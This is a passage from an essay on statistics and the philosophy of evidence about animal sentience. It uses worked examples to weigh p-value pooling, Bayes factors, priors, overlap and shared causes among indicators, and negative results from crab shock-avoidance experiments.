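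Fisher's method also gives very little weight to contrary results. Suppose four of the snail studies have p = 0.10 and the fifth has p = 0.99 because its results point strongly in the opposite direction. The combined p-value is still significant, at 0.048. This is reasonable when testing whether the snail shows at least one of the signs, since the absence of one sign does not cancel the presence of another, but it is less reasonable when testing whether the evidence converges. Stouffer's method, which averages the results so that opposite ones offset each other, gives 0.105 for the same five studies. It suits Rachael Brown's argument better because she wants to distinguish agreement from a mixed record.

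Birch's one-indicator rule requires significant evidence of "at least one" indicator, which is the same limited conclusion that Fisher's method supports. Five sound experiments with a combined p-value of 0.011 are significant evidence that the snail has at least one of five credible indicators. Together they satisfy the rule taken literally, although none of them would satisfy it alone. Neither Birch nor Rachael Brown makes this argument. Brown assumes that a species without a significant result for any single indicator fails the rule.

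Birch probably meant what she assumes. In his reply to her, he restated the bar as "at least one statistically significant experimental result showing at least one credible indicator", which most naturally describes one experiment and one indicator. But his demand for an objective and transparent standard does not exclude pooling, because a combined p-value is either below 0.05 or not, just like a single one. Lawmakers would have to name the pooling method, decide in advance which studies count, and restrict the pool to indicators on the published list. Otherwise, if one of the five studies measured only withdrawal from a pinprick, that reflex might be the only real effect behind the significant total.

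Even on this reading, the rule would admit only some of the evidence Rachael Brown wants to admit. Five studies with p = 0.20 would still fail. The rule would exclude anecdotes entirely, because a p-value requires calculating what chance would produce. A keeper who reports that an octopus nursed a wounded arm on three occasions has usually not recorded how often it behaved the same way without a wound, so no p-value can be calculated.

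### The streptokinase trials

In a well-known case from medicine, very large trials later tested what researchers could have learned by pooling smaller ones. Between 1959 and 1988, researchers ran 33 trials of intravenous streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, as a treatment for heart attacks. Lau, Antman and colleagues (1992), in *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction*, pooled these trials in the order they had appeared and recalculated the combined result after each one. The eight trials that had appeared by 1973, with 2,432 patients in total, were enough to show a statistically significant reduction in deaths. The odds of death were 26 per cent lower with the drug (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 41 per cent).

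Those eight trials averaged about 300 patients each. If 19 per cent of untreated patients die and the drug prevents a fifth of these deaths, a trial of that size will reach significance only about one time in seven. Like a team with ten snails, each trial was therefore too small to detect a real effect reliably. *Misleading meta-analysis* (Egger and Davey Smith, 1995) reports that the pooled effect was highly significant by 1977, after 15 trials, but doctors did not widely recommend this kind of treatment for another ten years. By then two large trials, GISSI and ISIS-2, had confirmed the effect. GISSI enrolled almost 12,000 patients and found a 19 per cent reduction in the risk of death. ISIS-2 enrolled more than 17,000 and found that streptokinase alone reduced the odds of death from vascular causes by 25 per cent.

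Boesen and Gluud (2024), in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction*, a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, dispute the usual moral that the large trials were unnecessary and that patients died while doctors waited for them. They first object that the total's first significant value is not conclusive, because each recalculation is another opportunity for a chance result. If there is no effect, someone who tests the data after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, will get a false positive about 14 per cent of the time. Boesen and Gluud therefore applied a threshold that starts out very strict and relaxes as patients accumulate. The total did not cross it until 1985, after GISSI and ISIS-2 had begun.

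Boesen and Gluud's second, more serious objection is that the earlier trials were too different and too flawed to pool. Some compared streptokinase with a placebo, others with glucose or with heparin, another drug that acts on clotting. Some were not blinded, and some had uncertain methods of assigning patients to treatments. No one had published a large, blinded, placebo-controlled trial before the two large trials began. Boesen and Gluud conclude that the large trials were justified.

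Their first objection depends heavily on assumptions. They estimated that a firm conclusion required 8,597 patients in the main analysis, but their estimates in other analyses ranged from 5,502 to 32,668, and they had not registered a protocol beforehand. The second objection doesn't depend on these numbers, and it also applies to research on snails. Combining studies reduces the uncertainty due to small samples but doesn't correct flaws in how the studies were done.

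The early total was close to what the large trials found, so the weak results pointed in the right direction in this case. But this is one case, and it is famous partly because of how it turned out. Egger and Davey Smith mention it at the start of an article about a treatment that had looked effective, safe and simple but was not.

Nearly all the streptokinase researchers counted deaths, which the treatment was meant to prevent, so they could also estimate the size of a common effect. The snail teams can't, because they measured five different things. None of these is pain, so however small the combined p-value becomes, someone still has to decide how strongly the indicators support sentience.

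### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule covers this further step. It describes how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis, and it is simplest when probabilities are written as odds. A probability of 5 per cent means odds of 1 to 19. The rule is then

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the snail is sentient divided by its probability if the snail is not. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 counts against sentience. The ratios of independent lines of evidence multiply. Lines of evidence are independent here if, once we know whether the snail is sentient, the result of one does not change the probability of another's result.

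Suppose a regulator starts with a 5 per cent probability that the snail is sentient and receives five independent lines of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. The first line raises the probability to only about 10 per cent. The second raises it to 17 per cent, the third to 30 and the fourth to 46. After the fifth, the odds are 32 to 19 and the probability is 63 per cent. A single line with a ratio of 10 would raise the initial 5 per cent to only 34 per cent.

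This is the best formal support for Rachael Brown's claim that several weak lines of evidence can justify what one strong line can, but it also shows that the claim fails when the lines are too weak. If each of the five lines has a ratio of 1.2, the combined ratio is about 2.5 and the probability rises from 5 to only 12 per cent. It would take thirteen such lines to outweigh the single line with a ratio of 10. Brown's article gives no measure of how weak the lines can be before they stop adding up to much.

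Bayes' rule also gives a different probability for each of her three patterns. If four lines have a ratio of 2 and one has a ratio of one half, the probability rises to 30 per cent, which is six times the starting value but less than half of what five favourable lines give. If one line favours sentience and four count against it to the same degree, the probability falls below 1 per cent. If two lines point each way and one is neutral, it stays at 5 per cent. A welfare scientist and a bioscience representative who disagreed about whether four results out of five amount to convergence could discuss the ratios instead.

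Anecdotes can be included in this calculation, since a likelihood ratio doesn't require a p-value. But someone would have to estimate how much more often keepers would tell such stories about sentient animals than about animals that only seemed sentient. The ratio might be 2 for a well-documented report from several keepers, and barely above 1 for a secondhand story.

### Bayes factors

Seth and Dienes proposed in 2017 that Birch build Bayesian reasoning into his framework. They describe it as a specific form of inference to the best explanation, so they regard it as a more exact version of what Birch was already doing. They would use it at both steps.

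At the detection step, a Bayes factor would replace the significance test. It compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Suppose the first is that 70 per cent of snails avoid the chamber where they received shocks, and the second is that they choose at random. If seven out of ten snails avoid the chamber, that result is about 2.3 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. Six out of ten is almost equally probable under both, so the experiment does not distinguish between them and the team should collect more data. Five out of ten is about 2.4 times as probable under random choice, which is modest evidence that the snails do not avoid the chamber. All three results would be non-significant in a significance test.

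The Bayes factor depends on what the first hypothesis predicts. Suppose the team has no idea how strong the avoidance might be and treats every rate from 50 to 100 per cent as equally likely. The Bayes factor for seven out of ten is then about 1.4 instead of 2.3, because many of the high rates in that range fit the data badly. Researchers have to state and defend such assumptions before they see the results, so that they cannot adjust the factor afterwards.

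Seth and Dienes would let other evidence shape the starting probability at the attribution step. Place avoidance might count for more in a species whose brain has something that works like the network linking the thalamus and cortex in mammals, which is closely associated with consciousness. They suggest that behavioural evidence may be enough for the common octopus, which there is already good reason to think sentient, but not for the nautilus, a distant relative for which they imagine a lower starting probability.

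Reporting Bayes factors would also separate the strength of the evidence from the decision about how much evidence is enough to act. If the huge number of fish people catch makes fish pain especially important, lawmakers could accept a lower Bayes factor as enough for a new policy without changing the scientific assessment of the evidence. This partly answers Birch's worry about experts whose priorities influence their reports, because a panel would no longer need to overstate its evidence to express concern for the animals.

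However, if lawmakers set the bar on the Bayes factor alone, they could treat an octopus and a nautilus alike even though the two had very different probabilities of being sentient. To reach a probability of 50 per cent, a species that starts at 20 per cent needs a combined Bayes factor of 4, while one that starts at 5 per cent needs 19. If lawmakers care about the probability of sentience, they should set the bar on that. They would then have to agree on a starting probability, which many people regard as the least scientific part of the calculation.

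### The limits of better detection

A larger sample or a smaller p-value improves only the detection step. Suppose 80 per cent of sentient species and 40 per cent of non-sentient species show place avoidance. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. If researchers establish beyond doubt that the snail shows place avoidance, the likelihood ratio for sentience is 80 divided by 40, or 2, and testing more snails would not raise it.

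The ratio for sentience is smaller when it is uncertain whether the species has the tendency. A result of seven avoiders out of ten is 2.3 times as probable if the species has the tendency as if it does not. Sentient species have it 80 per cent of the time, and non-sentient species 40 per cent. The relative probability of the data is therefore 0.8 × 2.3 + 0.2 × 1, or about 2.0, if the snail is sentient, and 0.4 × 2.3 + 0.6 × 1, or about 1.5, if it is not. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of only about 1.3.

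With these figures, the possible results for the snail, starting from 5 per cent, are as follows.

| Evidence | Probability of sentience |
|---|---|
| One indicator, established beyond doubt | 10% |
| Five indicators, each seen in 7 snails out of 10 | 18% |
| Five indicators, each seen in 28 snails out of 40 | 57% |
| Five indicators, each established beyond doubt | 63% |

The first two rows support Rachael Brown's view. Under Birch's rule, the snail would qualify for protection in the first row but, on the usual reading, not in the second, where it is more likely to be sentient. Stricter indicators do not reverse the order. If only 8 per cent of non-sentient species showed each indicator, one certain indicator would give a 34 per cent probability of sentience, and five poorly detected ones would give about 52 per cent. This holds only if the lines of evidence are independent, which is a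 demanding condition for five experiments on one species of snail.

The same arithmetic weakens the literal reading of the one-indicator rule, because a pooled test can satisfy its wording while giving almost no reason to attribute sentience. If 40 per cent of non-sentient species show any given indicator, and the indicators occur independently, 92 per cent of non-sentient species will show at least one out of five. Nearly all sentient species will too. Fisher's method establishes only that the snail has at least one of the five. That finding has a likelihood ratio of about 1.08 and raises the probability of sentience from 5 to 5.4 per cent. The five results contain more information, as the 18 per cent in the table shows, but the combined p-value discards it.

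This problem also affects Birch's rule as he meant it. If a single success is enough, the rule becomes easier to satisfy as researchers test for more indicators, for non-sentient animals as well as sentient ones. His insistence on demanding indicators helps, though no p-value can show that an indicator is demanding enough. If only 8 per cent of non-sentient species showed each indicator, about a third would show at least one of five, and the ratio would be nearly 3.

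### Where the prior probability comes from

These examples simply assumed a starting probability, usually called the prior. Critics of Bayesian methods often object that a prior reflects the prejudices of whoever chose it. The objection is especially understandable for animals, because researchers study sentience partly to avoid relying on the intuition that animals resembling humans must feel more.

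Seth and Dienes call such concerns "important but misplaced". They reply that priors should rest on evidence, for example from neuroanatomy, and that a Bayesian analysis requires people to state their priors so that others can challenge them. People who don't use Bayesian analysis can still rely on priors. For example, a regulator who dismisses five near misses in a snail but would take them seriously in a monkey is using an unstated prior.

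Stating the priors does not make people agree on them, however, and the choice makes a large difference.

| Starting probability | Five lines with ratio 2 | One line with ratio 10 | Five lines with ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24% | 9% | 2% |
| 5% | 63% | 34% | 12% |
| 20% | 89% | 71% | 38% |

A bioscience representative who starts with a 1 per cent probability that the snail is sentient and a welfare scientist who starts with 20 per cent can accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether it is probably sentient. Enough evidence would lead them to agree, but the precautionary principle is for cases in which there isn't enough. An expert panel could avoid part of the problem by publishing the combined likelihood ratio and letting readers apply their own priors. It would also have to make sure that nobody counted the animal's brain anatomy twice, once to raise the prior and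 again as one of the five lines of evidence.

The likelihood ratios can also be disputed, though Seth and Dienes discuss this much less. At the detection step, a team can calculate them from a stated hypothesis and the data. At the attribution step, they depend on how often non-sentient animals would show the indicator, which nobody can count. Dawkins in effect claims that this figure is high. If it were 60 per cent instead of 40, each established indicator would have a ratio of 1.33 instead of 2, and five of them would give the snail an 18 per cent probability of sentience instead of 63. Researchers could not settle which figure is right by testing any feasible number of additional snails.

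## When several lines share one cause other than sentience

Multiplying five likelihood ratios of 2 raised the snail's probability of sentience from 5 to 63 per cent, but this calculation is correct only if the five lines of evidence are independent. If the results tend to occur together for some reason other than sentience, a regulator who multiplies their ratios counts the same evidence more than once. Similarly, if five witnesses all heard about a robbery from the same neighbour, their combined testimony is only slightly stronger evidence than the neighbour's alone.

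Rachael Brown's argument relies on sentience explaining why weak lines of evidence agree, so a shared cause other than sentience is a problem for it. Lines of evidence can depend on one another because the indicators overlap by definition, because the studies used the same animals or came from the same laboratory, or because a single mechanism that involves no feeling produces all the behaviours.

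### Overlapping criteria

In *Animal sentience research*, Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022) defend eight criteria they had published earlier that year for judging whether crabs, lobsters and other animals feel pain. The more criteria an animal meets, the stronger the evidence that it feels pain. In *Independence, weight and priority of evidence for sentience*, the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine (2022) works out how the criteria depend on one another.

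| Criterion | What the animal has or does | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociception | Nerve cells that detect harm | Follows from 3 |
| 2. Sensory integration | Brain regions that combine information | Follows from 3 |
| 3. Integrated nociception | Links between the nerve cells in 1 and the regions in 2 | Entails 1 and 2 |
| 4. Analgesia | Painkilling chemicals, its own or administered, change its response to harm | Weak versions follow from 1, strong versions rely on 5 to 7 |
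| 5. Motivational trade-offs | Weighs harm against other needs | Supports 3, and so 1 and 2 |
| 6. Flexible self-protection | Tends a wound in a flexible way | Mostly separate |
| 7. Associative learning | Learns to link harm with other things | Mostly separate |
| 8. Analgesia preference | Seeks out painkillers when injured | Mostly repeats 5 and 7, and also satisfies 4 |

An animal that meets criterion 3 also meets 1 and 2 by definition, so one finding adds three to its score. If each criterion had a likelihood ratio of 2, three independent ones would raise the probability of sentience from 5 to 30 per cent, but criterion 3 alone would raise it only to 10 per cent. The link from trade-offs to criterion 3 is weaker, because trade-offs are only indirect evidence of the wiring.

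On criterion 4, Irvine argues that animals with a system for detecting harm always seem to have another that dampens it, and that this second system may respond to drugs chemically similar to the animal's own painkillers. An animal could therefore react to morphine simply because it has ordinary nociception. Under the framework, the drug's effect must be consistent with pain relief, but it is usually also consistent with the animal never having felt pain. Researchers could require stronger evidence, such as the drug altering trade-offs or learning, but they would then mostly be testing criteria 5 to 7 again.

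Irvine's example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has fewer than 400 neurons. It meets the criteria for nociception, analgesia and associative learning, and meeting three criteria counts as "substantial evidence" of sentience under the framework. (Irvine twice calls criterion 7 "analgesia preference", the name of criterion 8, but her discussion shows she means associative learning.) She thinks the worm is probably not sentient, because it fails many of the other criteria, including sensory integration. If she is right that analgesia comes with nociception, the worm's three points reflect only two findings, a system for detecting harm and some simple learning.

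Irvine recommends testing for trade-offs first, because a convincing result there bears on many other criteria, and then seeking independent evidence from criteria 6 and 7. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2022), in *Pain sentience criteria and their grading*, make a similar complaint and propose a shorter list. They consider flexible learning and prioritisation, together with relevant facts about the brain, sufficient for attributing pain.

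Crump and colleagues accept that their criteria are "not all fully independent". They still prefer a long list because nobody agrees on which few indicators are best, and because a little-studied species is more likely to have been tested for at least some of the indicators on a long list. They describe the grades as a rule of thumb that people may depart from if they give a reason, and they say that Irvine has given a possible reason for the worm. Another commentator, Andrews, by contrast, took the worm's results as evidence that it may be sentient. Crump and colleagues also offered to tighten criterion 7 so that it would no longer count the simplest form of conditioning, in which a single signal overlaps in time with the harm.

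This defence works well for the list as a way of sorting studies. Overlap can even help at the detection step, since a crab's trade-offs make it more credible that its brain has the connections criterion 3 describes. But the defence gives little support to adding up the criteria, because anyone who uses the total must already know about the overlaps to correct it.

### The same snails and the same laboratory

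Suppose the five snail teams had shared one tank of ten snails, and the same seven snails had shown every sign of pain. Pooling the results as if they came from 50 different snails gives a p-value of 0.003. But if a snail that shows one sign always shows the others, the teams have in effect tested only ten snails, seven of which showed signs of pain, and the p-value is 0.17. Something in the tank might also have affected every test. A parasite, for instance, could make snails sluggish and slow to feed, which several teams might record as a sign of pain.

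Studies on different animals can still share a laboratory's equipment, assumptions and habits of analysis. The two indicators that Birch cited for decapods, trade-offs in hermit crabs and place avoidance in shore crabs, both came from Robert Elwood's laboratory. It had also published its failure to reproduce the effect of morphine on crabs, so it doesn't report only results that favour pain. But a mistake in its usual methods could still have affected both indicators.

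Philosophers of science have long thought that varied evidence is better than evidence of one kind. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell used the word "consilience" for cases in which a theory devised to explain one class of facts also explains a quite different class. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, explained both the way planets disturb each other's orbits and the slow wobble of the Earth's axis. In 1981, William Wimsatt called a result robust if several independent ways of detecting it agree, and warned that robustness is an illusion when those ways share an unnoticed assumption.

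More recent philosophers have tested this idea with probability theory and found exceptions. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann began the discussion in 2002 with a model in which two agreeing reports from one instrument sometimes support a hypothesis more than two agreeing reports from separate instruments. *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* (Landes 2020) explains this result. Bovens and Hartmann assumed that an unreliable instrument gives random answers, so an instrument that gives the same answer twice is more likely to be reliable. This can support the hypothesis more than a matching answer from a second instrument would.

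Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that unreliable sources are often biased in one direction. A biased instrument repeats its error, so consistent results don't show that it is reliable. When he added this kind of bias to the model, two fully independent sources always gave more support than one. His version seems better suited to a laboratory with a flawed method, which would probably make the same mistake each time.

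But even with biased sources, a second positive result can reduce support for a hypothesis. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, give an example whose figures could describe a laboratory looking for two indicators in a species that is as likely to be sentient as not. There is a 75 per cent chance that the laboratory's methods are sound. If they are unsound, they always give the same result, which has a one in three chance of being positive. A sentient species has a 33 per cent chance of having each indicator, and a non-sentient species has only a 1 per cent chance.

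When the laboratory reports the first indicator, the probability of sentience rises from 50 to 79 per cent. When it reports the second as well, the probability falls to 67 per cent. Even a sentient species would have both indicators only about one time in nine, so a laboratory that always says "yes" is now the more likely explanation of the two reports. The probability of this bias rises from 8 per cent at the start to 39 per cent after the first report and 67 per cent after the second.

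The same formulas would give a probability of 93 per cent if an unconnected laboratory had reported the second indicator instead, and 94 per cent if that laboratory had repeated the first test and got the same result. With these figures, adding a second laboratory raises the probability far more than adding a second indicator from the same laboratory.

Claveau and Grenier find that testing a second indicator in the same laboratory is usually better than repeating the first, but is worse in 28 per cent of the possible combinations of figures. It is worse only when the share of sentient species that have an indicator is smaller than the share of non-sentient species that lack it. Birch's demanding indicators may well meet this condition, because many sentient animals would fail them. Landes has criticised a different result of Claveau's, about partly independent sources, for relying on an inconsistent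 measure of partial independence, but the laboratory example does not use that measure.

### One mechanism behind all five indicators

Even five unconnected laboratories that test different snails for clearly distinct indicators might all be observing the effects of one mechanism. Suppose that, as before, each indicator appears in 80 per cent of sentient species and 40 per cent of non-sentient ones. But now suppose that one non-sentient species in ten has neural machinery that produces all five without any feeling. To keep the overall rate at 40 per cent, each indicator must appear in a third of the other non-sentient species, and I assume that it does so independently there. The probabilities that a species shows all five are then

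sentient: 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328

non-sentient: 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)⁵ ≈ 0.104

The likelihood ratio is 0.328 divided by 0.104, or about 3.2, compared with 32 if the indicators were independent. The snail's probability of sentience rises from 5 per cent to only 14 per cent, instead of 63 per cent, even though each indicator taken alone still has a likelihood ratio of 2.

Adding indicators cannot solve the problem. If the machinery produces every indicator researchers think of testing, at least a tenth of non-sentient species will always pass the whole set. Even if all sentient species pass too, the ratio of the two pass rates cannot exceed 10, so a snail that starts with a 5 per cent probability of sentience can never get above about 34 per cent. That limit depends on the share of non-sentient species that have the machinery.

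| Non-sentient species with the machinery | Likelihood ratio of five indicators | Probability of sentience | Highest probability from any number of indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 63% | No limit below 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 17 | 47% | 84% |
| 1 in 10 | 3.2 | 14% | 34% |
| 1 in 4 | 1.3 | 6% | 17% |

Larger samples hardly help either when the indicators share a cause. With independent indicators, going from seven snails out of ten on each test to certainty about all five indicators raised the probability of sentience from 18 to 63 per cent. If one non-sentient species in ten has the machinery, the same change raises it only from 13 to 14 per cent. The 13 per cent from five poorly detected indicators is still slightly better than the 10 per cent from one certain indicator, as Rachael Brown's argument requires. If one in four has the machinery, the five poorly detected indicators give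 only 9 per cent and the advantage disappears.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes the same effect in police line-ups. In its model, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one 13 per cent of the time. In a badly run line-up, every witness has a 90 per cent chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If one line-up in a hundred is badly run and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95 per cent. Even if only one in ten thousand is badly run, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues see some sense in an ancient Jewish law that acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to condemn.

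Similarly, if the snail shows four of the indicators and definitely lacks the fifth, its probability of sentience is 37 per cent, well above the 14 per cent for all five, because the missing indicator rules out the machinery. These figures should not be taken too literally, because they assume that the machinery always produces every indicator and that sentient species pass or fail each test independently. Both assumptions are probably too simple. Even so, a regulator should not assume that showing every indicator is always the strongest evidence of sentience.

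### Candidates for a shared cause

Nobody knows how many non-sentient species have such machinery, or whether any do. Stauffer, commenting on Birch's proposal, offered rival explanations for three of its main indicators. An animal that gives itself painkillers might be addicted to them. An animal that trades off a shock against something else, or avoids the place where it received one, might disfavour the shock without finding it painful. Addiction explains only one of these behaviours, and Birch answered that researchers can make that explanation less likely by requiring evidence that animals take the drug only when injured. Disfavour without pain is a more serious rival because it would explain both trade-offs and place avoidance.

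Stauffer also argued that natural selection explains these behaviours better than sentience does. Birch replied that the two explanations don't compete, because natural selection explains why a behaviour evolved, while sentience, if present, helps produce it in the animal now. He is right, but selection could have favoured a mechanism that involves no feeling, so his reply leaves open whether the animal's mechanism involves any.

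Birch answered the charge of mere disfavour by pointing to his requirement that every credible indicator involve integrating information, since pain plausibly exists to guide decisions that draw on several kinds of it. But this requirement also makes his indicators likely to depend on one another. Human brains often integrate information unconsciously, and a brain that does so may produce many of the behaviours he accepts together.

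The shared cause could be a single internal scale on which an animal compares its options. Such a scale could let it trade off shocks against shells, learn to avoid dangerous places and choose a painkiller when injured. Crump and colleagues trace the criterion of motivational trade-offs to Michel Cabanac's version of this idea, in which pleasure is the common currency. Cabanac thought the scale was felt, but an unfelt scale would produce much the same behaviour. Crump and colleagues add that the hermit crab results fit another account equally well, in which a stronger shock gradually drives everything else out of the crab's attention.

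Marian Dawkins's objections also suggest a shared cause. In an essay completed in 2016, Dawkins pointed out that humans often have several routes to the same action, only some of which involve conscious experience. Her 2022 commentary on the eight criteria applies this to animals, many of which, she suggests, might be like humans "in unconscious mode". If so, an animal could pass many tests by the unconscious route, and the agreement between them would be little evidence of feeling. Dawkins also thinks simple machines could meet all eight criteria. This is most worrying if one general system for weighing harms and learning from them is enough to meet them all, because evolution might well produce such a system.

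Crump and colleagues reply that they know of no evidence that humans can unconsciously weigh a risk of injury against a reward, tend a wound flexibly or value painkillers in sophisticated ways. Some experiments had suggested that people can learn unconsciously which actions bring rewards, but later work indicated that they cannot when the stimuli are too brief or faint to notice. Crump and colleagues argue that if animals were like unconscious humans, they should not have abilities that humans have never shown unconsciously.

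This is reasonable evidence about human brains, though it may change, as it did for learning. It is weaker evidence about crabs and snails, whose brains may do the same thing differently. Crump and colleagues accept that a non-conscious animal could plausibly have evolved a way to do any one of these things. They think that as the list grows, an animal is less likely to do all of them without sentience. That follows if each ability needs its own unconscious mechanism, but a longer list makes little difference if one mechanism produces them all.

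### Tests that contrast felt and unfelt processing

If sentience and a rival mechanism predict the same behaviours, researchers need a test for which the two predict different results. The philosopher Patrick Butlin suggests strengthening the criteria for sentience by requiring evidence that an animal performs differently when a felt state carries the information than when an unfelt state does. Without such evidence, he argues, a sceptic can accept that an animal meets the criteria and still reasonably suspend judgement about whether it is sentient.

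Crump and colleagues describe how this might work with trace conditioning, a kind of learning in which a gap separates a signal from the event it predicts. A light might flash, for example, a second before a puff of air. Some human studies suggest that people learn the connection only if they are aware of it. Researchers could train animals this way under normal conditions, and then either mask the signal, for instance by showing another stimulus immediately afterwards, or give the animals a distracting task. If the animals are conscious, trace conditioning should occur under normal conditions but not when the signal is masked or the animals are distracted.

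Masking may simply weaken the signal, and a machine with limited processing capacity might also fail when distracted. As a control, researchers could check whether the animals still learn a simpler connection, in which the light stays on until the puff of air arrives. If masking disrupted both kinds of learning, a weak signal would be enough to explain the result. If it disrupted only trace conditioning, the animals would resemble humans in a more specific way, since humans can probably learn the simpler connection unconsciously.

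One good contrast test could provide more evidence than many more indicators of the old kind. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of all sentient species would show the contrast and only one in twenty non-sentient species would, whether or not they had the machinery. Observing the contrast in the snail would then have a likelihood ratio of 10 and raise its probability of sentience from 14 to about 62 per cent. Observing a sixth indicator that the machinery also produces would instead lower the probability from 14 to 12 per cent.

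The method still depends on an analogy with humans. Snails, unlike people, cannot report whether they saw a masked light, so researchers have to assume that masking removes any experience of the light a snail would otherwise have. The sceptic can also reply that a non-sentient brain might need a special process to bridge the gap, which masking might disrupt. This reply is less damaging than the original objection, because the proposed process must now share the human vulnerability to masking as well as a set of useful abilities.

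Crump and colleagues agree that such a pattern would be compelling evidence of sentience in invertebrates. They declined to add it to their framework, which they designed to assess existing studies, because in 2022 researchers were only beginning to look for it in invertebrates. Requiring it would have excluded almost every animal whose status was in dispute, including the crabs. The requirement would also be hard to apply to the snail. A team with ten snails would have to divide them between masked and unmasked conditions, or test the same snails repeatedly, and then look for a difference between two uncertain results.

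## Negative, missing and selectively published results

The calculations so far have assumed that the regulator has seen every study of the snail. Suppose fifteen other teams tested it, found nothing interesting and never wrote up their work. The regulator would see five studies out of five suggesting pain, when the full count was five out of twenty. Rachael Brown's argument depends on distinguishing many weak results for sentience from a few such results among many against it, and nobody can do that from the favourable results alone.

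Even when researchers publish negative results, others disagree about how much weight to give them, as happened with results on crabs in the 2017 debate.

### Woodruff and Elwood on failed tests

Woodruff objected to generalising from one experiment or species, citing two failed tests. Shore crabs learned to avoid a shelter where they had received electric shocks, but not in a slightly different experiment by the same researchers. Morphine seemed to relieve pain in two species of crab but not in a third.

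Robert Elwood, whose laboratory ran both failed tests, replied in *Assessing negative and positive evidence for animal pain* (2017). He argues that a significant result shows that the experimental conditions affected the animals, whereas a non-significant one shows only that these particular animals did not respond on that occasion. He concludes that "as a matter of logic, one negative result should not cancel a positive result".

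Whether he is right depends on the studies' power, which is the probability that a study will give a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Power rises with the size of the effect and the number of animals. If 70 per cent of the species would avoid the chamber, the test of ten snails had a power of about 15 per cent, and a test of 40 had about 81 per cent.

If there is no effect, a study with the usual 0.05 significance threshold gives a non-significant result 95 per cent of the time. If there is an effect and the study has 30 per cent power, it does so 70 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio of a non-significant result is therefore 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, which is only slight evidence against the effect. With 95 per cent power, the ratio is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, which is strong evidence against the effect.

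| Power | Likelihood ratio of a significant result | Likelihood ratio of a non-significant result | Non-significant results needed to cancel one significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3 | 0.89 | 10 |
| 30% | 6 | 0.74 | 6 |
| 80% | 16 | 0.21 | 2 |
| 95% | 19 | 0.05 | 1 |

Elwood is therefore right about small studies, but his claim does not follow from logic alone. If two studies each have 95 per cent power and only one finds the effect, their results cancel exactly. If the study that finds the effect has 30 per cent power and the one that doesn't has 95 per cent, the two results together count against the effect by a factor of about three.

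These ratios apply when all anyone knows about a study is whether it reached significance. The data may support a different conclusion. For example, the result of seven snails out of ten was not significant, but it had a Bayes factor of 2.3 in favour of avoidance. A regulator who files it under "negative" therefore counts evidence for the effect as evidence against it.

The ratios also concern only the detection step. Elwood has a better argument at the attribution step than the one he gives. Suppose that half of all sentient species show a demanding indicator and only one in twenty non-sentient species does. Finding the indicator then multiplies the odds of sentience by 10, but establishing its absence only roughly halves them, because many sentient species lack it too. Still, if finding an indicator would raise the probability of sentience, establishing its absence must lower that probability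 at least a little.

### Two experiments with crabs and shelters

Magee and Elwood (2013), in *Shock avoidance by discrimination learning in the shore crab*, tested 90 crabs individually in a brightly lit tank with a dark shelter at each end. Shore crabs strongly prefer the dark. In one shelter, a crab received a 10-volt shock through wires on its legs every five seconds until it left or two minutes had passed. The other shelter was safe. Each crab had ten trials. A shock on the first trial made no detectable difference to the crabs' second choice (p = 0.43), but those shocked on the second trial were more likely to switch shelters on the third (p = 0.018).

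Magee and Elwood tested in nine trials whether crabs switched shelters after a shock. If shocks had no effect, nine independent tests would give at least one significant result 37 per cent of the time. Chance is still a poor explanation of the overall pattern, because five of the nine trials gave significant results and the proportion of crabs choosing the shock shelter fell over the experiment (p = 0.005). Elwood emphasises evidence that crabs learned by the third trial, because pain should produce fast learning, but this evidence is weaker. A common correction for multiple tests divides the 0.05 limit by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0056. The results from the fourth and eighth trials meet that limit, but the result from the third does not.

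In the later experiment, each crab had access to only one shelter at a time. Magee and Elwood (2016), in *No discrimination shock avoidance with sequential presentation of stimuli*, divided the tank with an opaque partition and alternated each crab between the two halves, so that all the crabs would have similar experience of both shelters. After ten trials, they removed the partition and let the crabs choose. Of the 66 crabs that entered a shelter, 36 chose the safe one and 30 the one where they had received shocks (p = 0.46).

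The sample behind this negative result was large enough to detect a strong preference. If 70 per cent of crabs had learned to prefer the safe shelter, a test of 66 would have given a significant result more than 90 per cent of the time. The observed split of 36 to 30 is about 25 times as probable under random choice as under a 70 per cent preference. But it is almost no evidence for or against a weaker preference, such as 60 per cent.

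Elwood replies that the second task was harder. Animals in other experiments also learn less well when they meet two options in turn than when they meet them together, so he thinks the result is better evidence about the crabs' cognitive abilities than about pain. This is plausible, and Magee and Elwood had mentioned the difficulty when they introduced the experiment. But they had also predicted that crabs that feel pain and can learn the difference would avoid the shock shelter, and they acknowledged that their results were "only partially consistent with the idea of pain".

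Elwood also notes that the crabs in the second experiment found another way to avoid shocks. More of them left the shock shelter as the trials went on, and the 29 that left on both the first and the last shock trial left sooner on the last (p = 0.003). In the first experiment, the proportion leaving also rose, but crabs that left more than once received about as many shocks before their last exit as before their first (p = 0.94). Each experiment therefore showed one sign of learning that the other did not. If researchers count either sign as a success, they are more likely to get one by chance.

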